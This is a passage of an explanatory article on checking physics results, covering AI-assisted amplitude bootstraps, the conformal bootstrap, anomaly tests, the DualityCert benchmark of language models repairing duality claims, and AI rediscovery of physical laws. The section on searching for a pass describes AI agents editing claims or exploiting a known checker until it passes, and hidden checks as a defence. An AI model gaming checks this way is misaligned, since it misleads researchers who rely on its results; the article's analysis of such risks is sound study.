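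The agreement between the two methods is strong evidence, but the methods were not completely independent, because the same model wrote both sets of programs and both relied on the same research literature. Antipov also points out that Claude calculated the complete function only once, although it checked many parts and coefficients in several ways. Anthropic published the data and a description of the checks, but not the programs.

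A separate question is whether Claude really worked with so little help. In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel discloses that Anthropic paid him for the post, at a rate about the middle of what he would have earned from journalism, and could suggest only light edits. He has not seen the logs of Claude's work. He believes the account mainly because it largely fits what he would expect Claude Science to be able to do. He adds that the model is public, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and notice if Anthropic exaggerated. Whether the amplitude is right doesn't depend on any of this, since anyone with the data can test it against the known limits.

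### The same record by another route

A group led by Song He at the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing also reached nine loops. Song He and two students, Li Xiang and Jing Jirong, posted their data on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They used GPT-6 only to help with particular steps. *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* (韩, 2026) reports that the AI helped with the tedious work of imposing the physical conditions and automated part of the process, while the researchers devised the algorithms.

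Their main advance was to use the theory's symmetries at every step, whereas earlier calculations had largely used them at the end to filter or check the candidates. This split the problem into smaller pieces, so a single workstation could build the enormous list of candidates. Once everything was ready, the nine-loop calculation ran in under half a day. The group then improved the method and did ten loops within a day. These times exclude the years of earlier work on algorithms.

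He's group calculated the amplitude for two arrangements of helicities but obtained only the symbols. Claude obtained the complete function for only one arrangement, the one in the Parke–Taylor formula. Duality also gave He's group the form factor's ten-loop symbol, which has 538,819,472,142 terms.

### Why nobody had to read 30 billion terms

No person could check such an answer line by line. Checking was possible mainly because Dixon and others had spent more than a decade developing the recipe. Von Hippel calls it clear but not easy, and says good AI systems can now carry out this kind of recipe. He had expected nine loops to need a new technique to avoid an enormous amount of computation, but they did not.

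Having more conditions than unknowns also helped. As in the small example above, a wrong sign will usually leave the equations with no solution, so people can tell there is a mistake even if they don't know where it is. A condition not needed to find the answer can serve as a further test. The most convincing comparison is with another calculation prone to different errors, which is why the form-factor method was worth the effort.

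Even so, checking this result took more work, relative to finding it, than checking a factorisation does. The second method took about as much work as the first, and Dixon's two weeks of checking took longer than the computing. Very few people could have done his part. Dixon said Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors. The tests now exist as software, so further calculations of the same kind should be easier to check, and He's group plans to add its new algorithm to a package called AsymBoot. *BootLoops* (2026) introduces a toolkit that a language model operates to do exact calculations. AI wrote the toolkit, apart from modified copies of public software, and Anthropic funded the project.

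Tianji Cai, Dixon and colleagues had already tried AI on the problem in 2024. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the coefficients in the form factor's symbol, treating each word as a short text and its coefficient as the answer. The networks were right more than 98% of the time. That isn't good enough for an exact result unless the errors can be found, but the group already had tools for testing any candidate answer. Claude is also a transformer, and Dixon guesses it is about a million times larger than theirs.

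The work with transformers also encouraged the group to look for patterns in the coefficients. In 2025 they described many sequences of words whose coefficients follow a simple formula that they expect to hold at every loop order. *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (2025) uses similar sequences for seven particles, which are enough to fix one of the symbols through five loops without the usual information about particles that line up. A pattern like this can replace a condition that comes from physics, but it is riskier to rely on because it may fail at the next loop order.

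### Bootstrapping a critical point

The conformal bootstrap applies the same idea to a different problem. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each site on a grid has a tiny magnet that points up or down, and neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. Most of the magnets line up at low temperature and become disordered at high temperature. At the critical temperature in between, there are patches of aligned magnets of every size, and the pattern looks statistically the same when we zoom in or out. Physicists believe the pattern also has a larger set of symmetries, called conformal symmetry, which preserve angles but can change the scale from place to place.

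The critical exponents ν and η describe how the system behaves near this point. The typical patch size grows like |T − T_c|^(−ν) as the temperature T approaches the critical temperature T_c. At T_c itself, the correlation between two magnets a distance r apart falls like 1/r^(1+η) in three dimensions. Fluids at the end point of their boiling curve have the same ν and η as the Ising model, even though they are made of different things.

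To find these numbers, physicists consider the correlation among magnets at four points. Seen from far away, two nearby magnets act like a sum of simpler local quantities, called operators. Each operator has a scaling dimension Δ, which says how quickly its correlations fall with distance. We can pair point 1 with 2 and point 3 with 4, or pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both pairings describe the same four magnets and must give the same result. This is the crossing equation:

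Σ p_O [v^Δσ g_O(u, v) − u^Δσ g_O(v, u)] = 0

The sum runs over all the operators O that can appear. Here u and v are ratios of the distances between the four points, and Δσ is the scaling dimension of the magnet's own direction. Each g_O is a function that conformal symmetry determines from the dimension and spin of O. Each p_O is the square of a real number, so it cannot be negative. One term comes from a trivial operator, and its p is 1.

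There are infinitely many unknowns, so solving this equation directly is hopeless. But it is possible to prove that some trial values cannot work. Suppose that p and q cannot be negative and that they must satisfy both of these equations:

3 + p − 2q = 0

−1 + p + 3q = 0

Adding them gives 2 + 2p + q = 0. The left side is at least 2, so no values of p and q can work, and we don't need to test any.

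The conformal bootstrap does this on a much larger scale. Taking derivatives of the crossing equation at one chosen point gives a long list of equations. A computer then searches for a weight for each equation so that, in the weighted sum, the trivial operator contributes a positive number and no other operator allowed by the trial values contributes a negative one. If it finds them, the sum would have to be positive, but the crossing equation requires it to be zero, so the trial values are impossible. Mathematicians call this set of weights a linear functional.

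The functional is a certificate that proves the trial values wrong, given the assumptions. Finding it can take a large amount of computing, but somebody else can check it without repeating the search or knowing how the computer found it. The check takes more work than the sum above because it has to cover a continuous range of dimensions and every possible spin. There is no matching certificate that trial values are right. If the computer finds no functional, a longer list of equations might still exclude the values.

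### Nearly eight digits for the Ising model

To narrow the possibilities enough, physicists have to assume that only two of the Ising model's operators have a dimension below 3. This corresponds to the experimental fact that bringing a magnet to its critical point requires adjusting just two things, the temperature and the external magnetic field. Together with crossing equations for more than one kind of operator, this assumption rules out all values of the two dimensions except those in a tiny island.

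Cyuan-Han Chang, Vasiliy Dommes and colleagues shrank the island further in 2024. They found dimensions of 0.518148806 for the magnet's direction and 1.41262528 for the energy, with uncertainties of 24 and 29 in the last two digits. The exponents follow from η = 2Δσ − 1 and ν = 1/(3 − Δε), where Δε is the dimension of the energy:

| Method | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal bootstrap, 2024 | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 |
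| Computer simulation, 2021 | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 | 0.036284 ± 0.000040 |
| Neutron scattering from a magnet, 1987 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | – |

Martin Hasenbusch's simulation modelled magnets on a grid without assuming conformal symmetry, so its agreement with the bootstrap supports the bootstrap's assumptions, though only to about four digits. In the neutron experiment, David Belanger and Hideki Yoshizawa studied iron difluoride, a magnetic crystal that behaves like the Ising model near its critical point. Their value for ν also agrees, but its uncertainty is about 80,000 times that of the bootstrap value. An experiment like this could not come close to testing most of the bootstrap's digits.

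In 2021 Gergely Kántor, Vasilis Niarchos and Constantinos Papageorgakis applied AI to the crossing equation, using reinforcement learning to search for dimensions and coefficients that nearly satisfied a truncated version of it. This approach can produce estimates for theories in which the usual method gives only weak limits. But nearly satisfying the equation doesn't certify a solution, because the remaining error might come from the omitted terms or the solution might be wrong. A functional is much safer to accept from an AI system, because a checker can test it without trusting the system that produced it.

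### When there are too few conditions

Planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills and the Ising model are unusually favourable cases. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the real theory of quarks and gluons, has less symmetry and more complicated amplitudes. *Bootstrapping Six-Gluon QCD Amplitudes* (2025) reports the first successful symbol bootstrap of a gluon amplitude in QCD beyond one loop. The calculation reached two loops for one arrangement of helicities in the limit of many colours, and it fixed only the part of the amplitude with the longest words. In N=4 super-Yang–Mills every word has the maximum length, but QCD amplitudes also have shorter ones, which need separate work. The QCD bootstrap was still at two loops (*Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, 2026) in the summer when Claude reached nine loops in N=4 super-Yang–Mills.

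The list of candidates can also be incomplete. With ten particles, even N=4 super-Yang–Mills has two-loop amplitudes that involve elliptic integrals, which no combination of the usual words can represent. If physicists left these integrals out of the ansatz, the equations might have no solution, which would reveal the mistake. But with too few conditions, the equations might still have a solution, and it would be wrong.

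The conformal bootstrap has the same weakness. Many theories satisfy the crossing equation, and the Ising island appears only after physicists assume how many operators have a low dimension. For many other theories, they do not know what to assume, or the assumptions leave a large region of possible values. The equation does not apply to theories without conformal symmetry, such as QCD and the Standard Model. Physicists have bootstraps for these theories too, but the conditions are weaker and usually give a range of values instead of a single answer.

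## What do symmetry and anomaly checks show about a proposed theory?

Recursions and bootstraps test calculations within an existing theory. Physicists also have to judge proposed theories, such as a new list of particles and forces, and claims that two theories describe the same physics. Many of the tests for these need only simple arithmetic. Nearly all of the tests check necessary conditions, so a failure is usually more informative than a pass.

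### Units and symmetries

The quickest test is dimensional analysis, which compares the units on the two sides of an equation. A pendulum takes 2π√(L/g) seconds to swing back and forth, where L is its length in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. L/g has units of seconds squared, so the square root is in seconds. Dimensional analysis reveals the mistake if a student writes √(g/L), which has the wrong units, but not if the student forgets the 2π, because a pure number has no units.

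Symmetry checks are almost as quick. If a law is the same in every direction, the energy of a moving ball can depend on vₓ² + v_y² + v_z², but not on vₓ² + 2v_y² + v_z², which changes when we turn our axes. In quantum field theory, physicists write a theory as a sum of terms, each a product of fields, and every term has to respect the theory's symmetries. For the symmetry behind electric charge, this means the charges in each term must add up to zero. A computer can check this instantly, but many different terms usually pass, and the check doesn't show which of them describe nature.

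### Anomalies that must cancel

A theory can pass these tests and still lose a symmetry once physicists include quantum effects, a failure they call an anomaly. It comes from triangular loop diagrams, in which a fermion (a matter particle such as an electron or quark) travels around the triangle and another particle, often a force carrier, attaches at each corner.

Some anomalies are harmless. One causes the neutral pion, a short-lived particle made of quarks, to decay into two photons. But an anomaly in a gauge symmetry makes a theory inconsistent. A gauge symmetry is a redundancy in the description, like the arbitrary reference direction in a gluon's polarisation vector, and physicists rely on it to remove unphysical states with negative probabilities. If the symmetry fails, they can no longer remove those states, so the fermions' contributions to a gauge anomaly must cancel.

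In the Standard Model, much of this test is a sum of fractions. Every particle has a hypercharge Y, which is closely related to its electric charge. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed fermions differently, so physicists put them all in one list by replacing each right-handed particle with its antiparticle, which is left-handed and has the opposite hypercharge. One generation, or family, of matter particles then has 15 members:

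| Left-handed field | Number | Y | Number × Y | Number × Y³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down quarks, in three colours | 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Anti-up quarks | 3 | −2/3 | −2 | −8/9 |
| Anti-down quarks | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Electron and neutrino | 2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Positron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 | 0 |

The triangle with a hypercharge force carrier at every corner gives the sum of the cubes:

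1/36 − 8/9 + 1/9 − 1/4 + 1 = 0

The triangle with gravitons at two corners gives the plain sum of the hypercharges, which is also zero. Two more sums, one combining hypercharge with the weak force and the other with the strong force, are zero too.

Nobody designed the Standard Model to pass this test. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) explains that physicists discovered anomalies only around 1969, quite late in the theory's development. The anomalies cancel only with both quarks and leptons (the electron and neutrino), because the quarks contribute −3/4 to the sum of the cubes and the leptons +3/4. *Field Theory and Standard Model* points out that a version with no quarks, or with four colours of quark, would be inconsistent.

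A physicist could try to fix the four-colour version by changing the hypercharges, and *On the Large-N_c Limit and Electroweak Interactions* gives the condition they must meet for any number of colours. But in 1982 Edward Witten found another kind of anomaly that doesn't depend on hypercharge. The weak force acts on left-handed fermions in pairs, and a theory avoids this anomaly only if the number of pairs is even. One generation has four pairs, one for each colour of quark and one for the leptons. A fourth colour would make it five, or 15 in three generations, which is still odd.

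The conditions can be very restrictive for a fixed list of particles. Lohitsiri and Tong (2019), in *Hypercharge Quantisation and Fermat's Last Theorem*, ask which hypercharges would be consistent for one generation with the known strong and weak charges. Apart from an overall scale and a swap of the two right-handed quarks, the only possibilities are the hypercharges found in nature and a trivial set in which most of them are zero. If hypercharge comes in whole-number units, the gravitational sum isn't needed, because the other conditions reduce to Fermat's equation x³ + y³ = z³, which has only trivial whole-number solutions.

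### Particles that pass but do not exist

The conditions are much easier to meet if we can choose the particles. Six particles with charges 5, −4, −4, 1, 1 and 1 pass both tests, because the charges add up to zero and so do their cubes: 125 − 64 − 64 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. *General solution to the U(1) anomaly equations* (Costa, Dobrescu and Fox, 2019) also gives a set of 15, the same number as in one generation of the Standard Model. Three have charge 8, seven have −7, four have 6 and one has 1. The charges add up to 24 − 49 + 24 + 1 = 0, and their cubes to 1536 − 2401 + 864 + 1 = 0. This set passes both tests exactly, as the Standard Model does, but nobody has ever found a family of particles with these charges.

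Checking both the sum of the charges and the sum of their cubes catches more mistakes than checking only one. For example, charges of 1, 12, −9 and −10 pass the cubic test because 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³. But they add up to −6, so a theory with these four particles would be inconsistent once it included gravity.

Allanach, Davighi and Melville (2018), in *An Anomaly-free Atlas*, counted the ways the known matter particles could be charged under a new force similar to electromagnetism. They allowed whole-number charges from −10 to 10 and imposed six anomaly conditions. Only about three in a trillion of the possible assignments pass, but that leaves 23,800, which a laptop found in 20 seconds. Adding three right-handed neutrinos, which many physicists expect to exist, raises the number to 21,546,920. One of these assignments may be correct, or none if there is no such force. Allanach and colleagues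 also explain that an assignment that fails could still be correct, since undiscovered heavier particles could cancel the anomaly.

A fourth generation of quarks and leptons would automatically pass the anomaly check, because the Standard Model's anomaly sums vanish within each generation. Physicists needed a collider to test that idea. Extra heavy quarks would change how often collisions produce Higgs bosons, and *Searches for Higgs bosons in pp collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2013) found that the boson discovered the year before does not fit the simplest kind of fourth generation. Experiments have also ruled out the simplest version of SU(5) unification, another anomaly-free theory.

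### Anomalies that must match

Anomalies in symmetries other than gauge symmetries don't have to cancel. But Gerard 't Hooft showed that they must be the same in a theory's short-distance and long-distance descriptions. The short-distance description might be in terms of quarks, for example, and the long-distance one in terms of particles the quarks combine into.

*TASI 2003 Lectures on Anomalies* explains why whatever a theory's particles turn into at long distances must have the same anomaly as the original particles, assuming the symmetry itself survives there. If we turn the symmetry into a gauge symmetry with an extremely weak force, and add fermions that feel only this force and exactly cancel the anomaly, the enlarged theory is consistent. It must therefore also be consistent at long distances. The added fermions make the same contribution there, so whatever the original particles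 have turned into must still cancel it.

Physicists use these 't Hooft anomalies to test dualities, which are claims that two differently written theories describe the same physics. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg proposed a duality between supersymmetric relatives of QCD. The "electric" theory has N_c colours and N_f types, or flavours, of quark. The "magnetic" theory has N_f − N_c colours, its own N_f flavours of quark, and additional particles called mesons. The two theories differ at short distances and have different numbers of gluons, but Seiberg claimed that they describe the same physics at long distances. When the forces in one theory are strong, the forces in the other can be weak, which makes the duality useful for calculations but also hard to test directly.

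Suppose the electric theory has three colours and five flavours, so the magnetic one has two colours. Both have a symmetry that gives each fermion an R-charge, and 't Hooft's argument requires the sum of the charges and the sum of their cubes to match:

| Theory | Fermions | R-charge of each | Sum of charges | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 8 partners of gluons | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| | 30 quarks and antiquarks | −3/5 | −18 | −6.48 |
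| | Total | | −10 | 1.52 |
| Magnetic | 3 partners of gluons | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | 20 quarks and antiquarks | −2/5 | −8 | −1.28 |
| | 25 partners of mesons | −1/5 | −5 | −0.20 |
| | Total | | −10 | 1.52 |

If we had given the magnetic theory three colours by mistake and kept the R-charges the same, its first total would have been 8 − 12 − 5 = −9, and the claim would have failed.

### When a match is misleading

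A match like this can be misleading, even when it looks too good to be an accident. In *Misleading Anomaly Matchings?*, Brodie, Cho and Intriligator studied a family of supersymmetric theories, one for each whole number N from 5 up. The anomalies match exactly if the particles at long distances are simple composites that don't interact. For every N, the R-charges add up to N − 1 in both descriptions, and the sums of their cubes also agree.

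Brodie and colleagues nevertheless argue that the simple picture is wrong. If it were right, giving the matter particles a mass would break supersymmetry. But when the particles are very heavy, they drop out and leave a well-understood theory whose N − 2 lowest-energy states are all supersymmetric. They explain the coincidence by a formal mathematical relation to another family of theories, so the infinitely many matches were not independent pieces of evidence.

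In *'t Hooft Anomaly Matching for QCD*, Terning found several different theories whose anomalies match those of ordinary, non-supersymmetric QCD, and concluded that matching alone is not restrictive enough to establish a duality.

Physicists have looked for further tests to separate real matches from flukes. Intriligator (2005), in *IR Free or Interacting?*, suggests calculating the central charge for each competing picture and choosing the picture with the larger value. The central charge roughly measures how many independent fields a theory has at long distances. This rule was correct in every tested case where physicists already knew the answer, but it is a conjecture.

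The superconformal index is a more established test. It is a signed count of states that stays the same as the forces get stronger, so physicists can calculate it where the forces are weak. Two dual theories must have the same index, so an infinite list of numbers has to agree. However, states that cancel in pairs don't show up in the index, so theories with the same index could still differ. *Superconformal Index Identities for Dual Gauge Theories* (Huang, Ren and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that a simplified index agrees for an infinite series of proposed dual pairs. Kulanthaivelu checked and presented the proof, starting from an argument generated by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Huang and colleagues then prove a more detailed version. They note that such theorems are true of the index integrals whether or not the duality holds. Proving that the two indices are equal therefore doesn't prove the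 duality.

### DualityCert

Yu (2026), in *DualityCert*, automated some of these checks and studied how well language models can use them. Physicists have put some anomaly conditions into Lean, but Yu knows of no proof assistant that can even state Seiberg duality. DualityCert runs the tests that physicists themselves rely on. A user enters two theories, each as a network of gauge groups with matter fields connecting them, and the software makes four kinds of check:

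- **Anomalies.** Gauge anomalies must cancel in each theory, and 't Hooft anomalies must match between them.
- **Interactions.** Every term in the superpotential, the formula for certain interactions, must respect the gauge symmetries and have a total R-charge of 2.
- **Central charge.** The two theories must have the same value.
- **Chiral ring.** The two theories must have matching lists of certain simple combinations of fields, up to a set length or R-charge.

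A claim gets a certificate if it passes at least one check and fails none. The checks are exact and take little enough computation to run thousands of times.

Yu started with pairs of theories that pass and broke one theory in each pair. The 145 broken claims include 38 with a missing interaction term, 13 with a flipped sign, 52 with a wrong R-charge and 42 with the wrong number of colours in one of the gauge groups. A language model then had to edit the broken theory until the pair passed. Yu fixed the analysis before collecting the main data and ran every method three times. These are the average success rates:

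| Method | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Up to five rounds, told only that the last one failed | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Up to five rounds, told which checks failed | 15% | 23% | 26% |
| The three methods above in turn, up to eleven attempts | 32% | 32% | 45% |
| Up to eleven independent attempts | 42% | 17% | 54% |

Retrying helped every model, even when told only that the last attempt had failed. The gain over a single attempt was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat, 7.1 for Qwen-Plus and 11.5 for MiniMax-M2.5. Telling the model which checks had failed added 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus. When Yu replaced the names of the checks with meaningless labels, Qwen-Plus did 6.4 points worse. Neither effect was detectable in the other two models.

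The best way to use eleven attempts also depended on the model. Going through the three methods in turn beat independent attempts by 14.7 points for Qwen-Plus, but lost by 10.3 for DeepSeek-Chat and by 9.0 for MiniMax-M2.5. DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus did about equally well with the three methods in turn, so the reversal comes mostly from DeepSeek-Chat doing better than Qwen-Plus with independent attempts, and Yu's experiment can't show why it did. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because an unusable reply ended a series of retries but not a series of independent attempts. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026. Yu tried only DeepSeek-Chat on claims with two errors, and it repaired at most 7% of them with any method.

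A certificate means only that the software found no inconsistency in what it tested. DualityCert doesn't check for Witten's anomaly, although many of the theories contain SU(2), the gauge group that this anomaly affects. It compares indices only if the user asks. It takes the R-charges from the claim without working out which are correct at long distances, and its chiral-ring comparison leaves out quantum corrections. A correct claim could also fail, because one of the SU(2) checks enforces a convention that physics doesn't require, and because a duality can change the length of a combination of fields.

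The experiment also doesn't measure how often wrong claims pass. Yu kept only broken claims that the software had caught, and counted a repair as successful if the software accepted it. A repaired pair might be a real duality, or it might have an error that the software misses.

### How much a pass is worth

If we know a check's false-pass rate and how likely a claim was to be right beforehand, we can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the claim is to be right after it passes. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is right, right claims always pass, and 1% of wrong claims pass too. The odds that a claim is right start at 1 to 999. Wrong claims are a hundred times less likely to pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by 100. They become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Passing a second independent check with the same false-pass rate raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%.

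The second pass is worth much less if the two checks tend to miss the same errors:

| Share of wrong claims passing the first check that also pass the second | Probability of being right after both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent checks) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

DualityCert's central-charge check is an example of the last row. It calculates the central charge as (3/32)(3A − B), where A is the sum of the cubes of the R-charges and B is the sum of the R-charges. If both sums match between the two theories, the central charges must match too, so passing this check adds no evidence beyond the anomaly matching. The index and the anomalies are also related. *Mathematical structures behind supersymmetric dualities* (2015) states that all of 't Hooft's matching conditions follow from mathematical properties of the formulas for the two indices.

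AI judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding more judges may therefore help little, and can even make an accepted answer more likely to be wrong.

A theory's starting probability of being right matters as much as the checks, and for a new theory it is usually a guess. If one claim in ten is right, and a check passes every right claim and 1% of wrong ones, a claim that passes has about a 92% chance of being right. An experienced physicist's proposal may deserve a much higher starting probability than one of a million machine-generated proposals, even if both pass the same tests.

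### Searching for a pass

Making more attempts doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. In the example above, the probability after one pass stays at 9% however many independent attempts there are. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed the practical effect with computer code. They let language models keep trying until a program passed a standard set of tests, then ran a larger, hidden set. When a weaker model's program passed the standard tests, it was more likely than a stronger model's to fail the hidden ones. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a stronger one, however many attempts they made.

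A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they can be harder to catch. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that wrong answers from more capable models are more likely to pass. The false-pass rate therefore depends on the model as well as the checker, so physicists who measured it on one model's mistakes would have to measure it again for the next model.

Editing a claim until it passes is even riskier. Suppose the main idea is wrong, and an AI agent tries 100 variations of the details, each with a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a right idea would always pass, finding a version that passes multiplies the odds that the idea is right by only about 1.6, compared with 100 for a single attempt. An agent that understands the check can pass it even more often. Costa and colleagues found a general formula that turns almost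 any choice of n − 2 whole numbers into n charges that satisfy both the linear and the cubic condition. Anyone can use the formula to produce as many passing sets as they like, so a pass obtained this way is no evidence that the particles exist.

One defence is to keep part of the test hidden. For 111 of the 145 broken claims, DualityCert compared combinations of up to three fields while the model was working, but up to five in the final check. For the other 34, the two checks were the same. The software also showed the models at most which checks had failed, not the numbers. Seeing the numbers would have made it easier to adjust a charge until the totals agreed. The software rejected exact copies of the unbroken theory, because every theory matches itself. A copy with the fields renamed would presumably match just as well, so this rule stops only the simplest form of copying.

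A hidden check stays useful only until someone uses its results to improve the claims. Physicists sometimes get a fresh one by discovering a new consistency condition. *'t Hooft Anomaly Matching for Discrete Symmetries* extended 't Hooft's test to symmetries that work only in fixed steps, such as turning a square by 90 degrees. Several existing proposals failed the new conditions, including some theories that were supposed to be dual to themselves. Their proposers could not have adjusted them to pass, because the conditions were not yet known.

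## What does it show when AI rediscovers a known law from data?

Anomaly and symmetry checks can rule out a theory without any measurements. A proposed law of nature must also agree with data, and when the data already exist, a computer can check this in seconds. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI systems can find the law behind old or simulated measurements.

### Searching for a formula

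Fitting a straight line to data means choosing two numbers, a slope and an intercept. In symbolic regression, a program also searches for the form of the equation. The user supplies a table of measurements and a list of ingredients, such as variables, constants and basic arithmetic operations, and the program tries different combinations of the ingredients.

The number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of operations. With one variable, one adjustable constant and the operations +, −, × and ÷, there are 16 ways to write a formula with one operation, 5,120 with three, and about 36 trillion with ten, though many of these are the same formula written differently. Programs can't try them all, and many instead use a method modelled on breeding. The program starts with random formulas, adjusts the constants in each one to fit the data, and keeps the formulas with the smallest errors.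 It then makes new formulas by changing part of one or swapping parts between two, and repeats this many times.

A long enough formula can fit every data point, including the ones that are slightly wrong. Programs therefore penalise length, for example by minimising error + λ × length, where λ is the penalty for each extra symbol. Researchers also hold back some of the data and test the formula on it after the search. A formula that has fitted the errors in the first set will usually do badly on the second.

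Kepler's third law makes a good example. It relates the length of a planet's year, P, to its average distance from the Sun, a (strictly, half the long axis of its oval orbit). We can measure P in Earth years and a in units of the Earth's distance, so that both are 1 for the Earth. Suppose the program sees Mars, with a = 1.5237, and Jupiter, with a = 5.2029, while we hold back Mercury, with a = 0.38710:

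| Formula | Mars | Jupiter | Mercury (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = a | 1.5237 | 5.203 | 0.38710 |
| P = a² | 2.3217 | 27.070 | 0.14985 |
| P = a^1.5 | 1.8808 | 11.868 | 0.24084 |
| P = a^1.4997 | 1.8806 | 11.862 | 0.24091 |
| Measured P | 1.8808 | 11.862 | 0.24084 |

The third formula is Kepler's law, usually written P² = a³. The fourth fits Mars and Jupiter slightly better overall, so a program that minimized only the error would choose it. A penalty for length counts against its more complicated exponent. A clearer reason to reject it is that it makes Mercury's year about 36 minutes too long, while Kepler's law gets that year right to five digits.

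### What the formula leaves out

Kepler's law is still slightly wrong for Jupiter, and better measurements would not remove the error. P²/a³ is 1.000 for Mars but 0.999 for Jupiter. Newton's theory explains the difference using two things missing from the table.

The first is force. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²a/P². If P² is proportional to a³, this acceleration is proportional to 1/a², which is Newton's inverse-square law of gravity. But to get from acceleration to force we need Newton's laws of motion, which aren't contained in a list of distances and periods.

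The second is the planet's own mass. The planet pulls on the Sun as well, so both of them move, and the full formula is

P² = 4π²a³ / (G(M + m))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and m is the planet's. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, which lowers its ratio by about 0.1%. For Mars the effect is less than one part in a million. A program that receives only a and P can't discover this, because mass is not among its ingredients. The exponent 1.4997 did well on Jupiter only because it happened to imitate the effect of Jupiter's mass, and it failed on Mercury because Mercury is light.

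### From BACON to AI Feynman

Kepler's law was also one of the first laws a computer rediscovered. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote a program called BACON, which looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. If two columns of numbers rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. Langley chose to give it the planets' distances from the sun (a) and their orbital periods (P), and these rules led from a/P to a²/P and then to a³/P², which is the same for every planet.

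In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used an evolutionary search to find equations that described motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums. Their program, later sold as Eureqa, found conservation laws and other standard equations of mechanics. They said it had needed no prior knowledge of physics, but Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2012 that the program's method for scoring candidate equations already contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, a general formulation of mechanics. The search had therefore filled in the details of a framework that people had supplied.

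Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark openly used physics in their program AI Feynman (2020). It checks units first, then trains a neural network to fit the data and uses the network to look for simplifications, such as a result that depends only on the distance between two objects. It recovered all 100 equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71.

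Unlike these programs, language models have been trained on many physics books, so one that produces Kepler's law from a table of orbits may have recalled the law instead of inferring it from the data.

### Laws that no textbook contains

Several groups have tried to get around this problem by changing the laws. NewtonBench (2025) alters familiar equations, for example by making gravity fall off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that even a little noise in the data halved their performance.

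Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with stranger physics, including invisible particles, forces that change with time and extra dimensions. A model chooses where to place test particles, sees how they move, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. To pass, it needs both accurate predictions and a nearly complete explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models, passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and half with five.

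Better predictions often did not come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to real research in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collecting 118 problems from six sciences, along with published formulas and about 8 million data points. They first measured how much the models remembered by describing the variables and asking for the formula without any data. On 11 problems, all fourteen models recalled the formula, and on 46, none did.

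They then added new terms to the published formulas and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered law. Remembering the published formula helped the models recover that part of the law. On average, they recovered it in 92% of the problems where all of them remembered the formula and 61% of those where none did. But remembering it made no difference to how often they found the whole law, which was 12% to 13% of the time either way. GPT-6 did far better, finding the whole law in 42% of all problems and 39% of those where no model remembered the formula.

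In another part of the test, the models used the real data to try to beat the published formulas. Huang and colleagues scored how well each new formula fitted held-back data and, separately, whether it made scientific sense. The two scores were barely related. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more sensible only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula had a peak corresponding to a resonance that does not exist.

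Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used almost no numbers to begin with. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday observations from an unfamiliar world, such as a block that moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. It had to work out the rules, restate them precisely and use them to predict new cases, without using words like "acceleration" or "energy". Each model had five tries at each world, and passed only if it got every step right:

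| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force sets speed, not acceleration (F = mv) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

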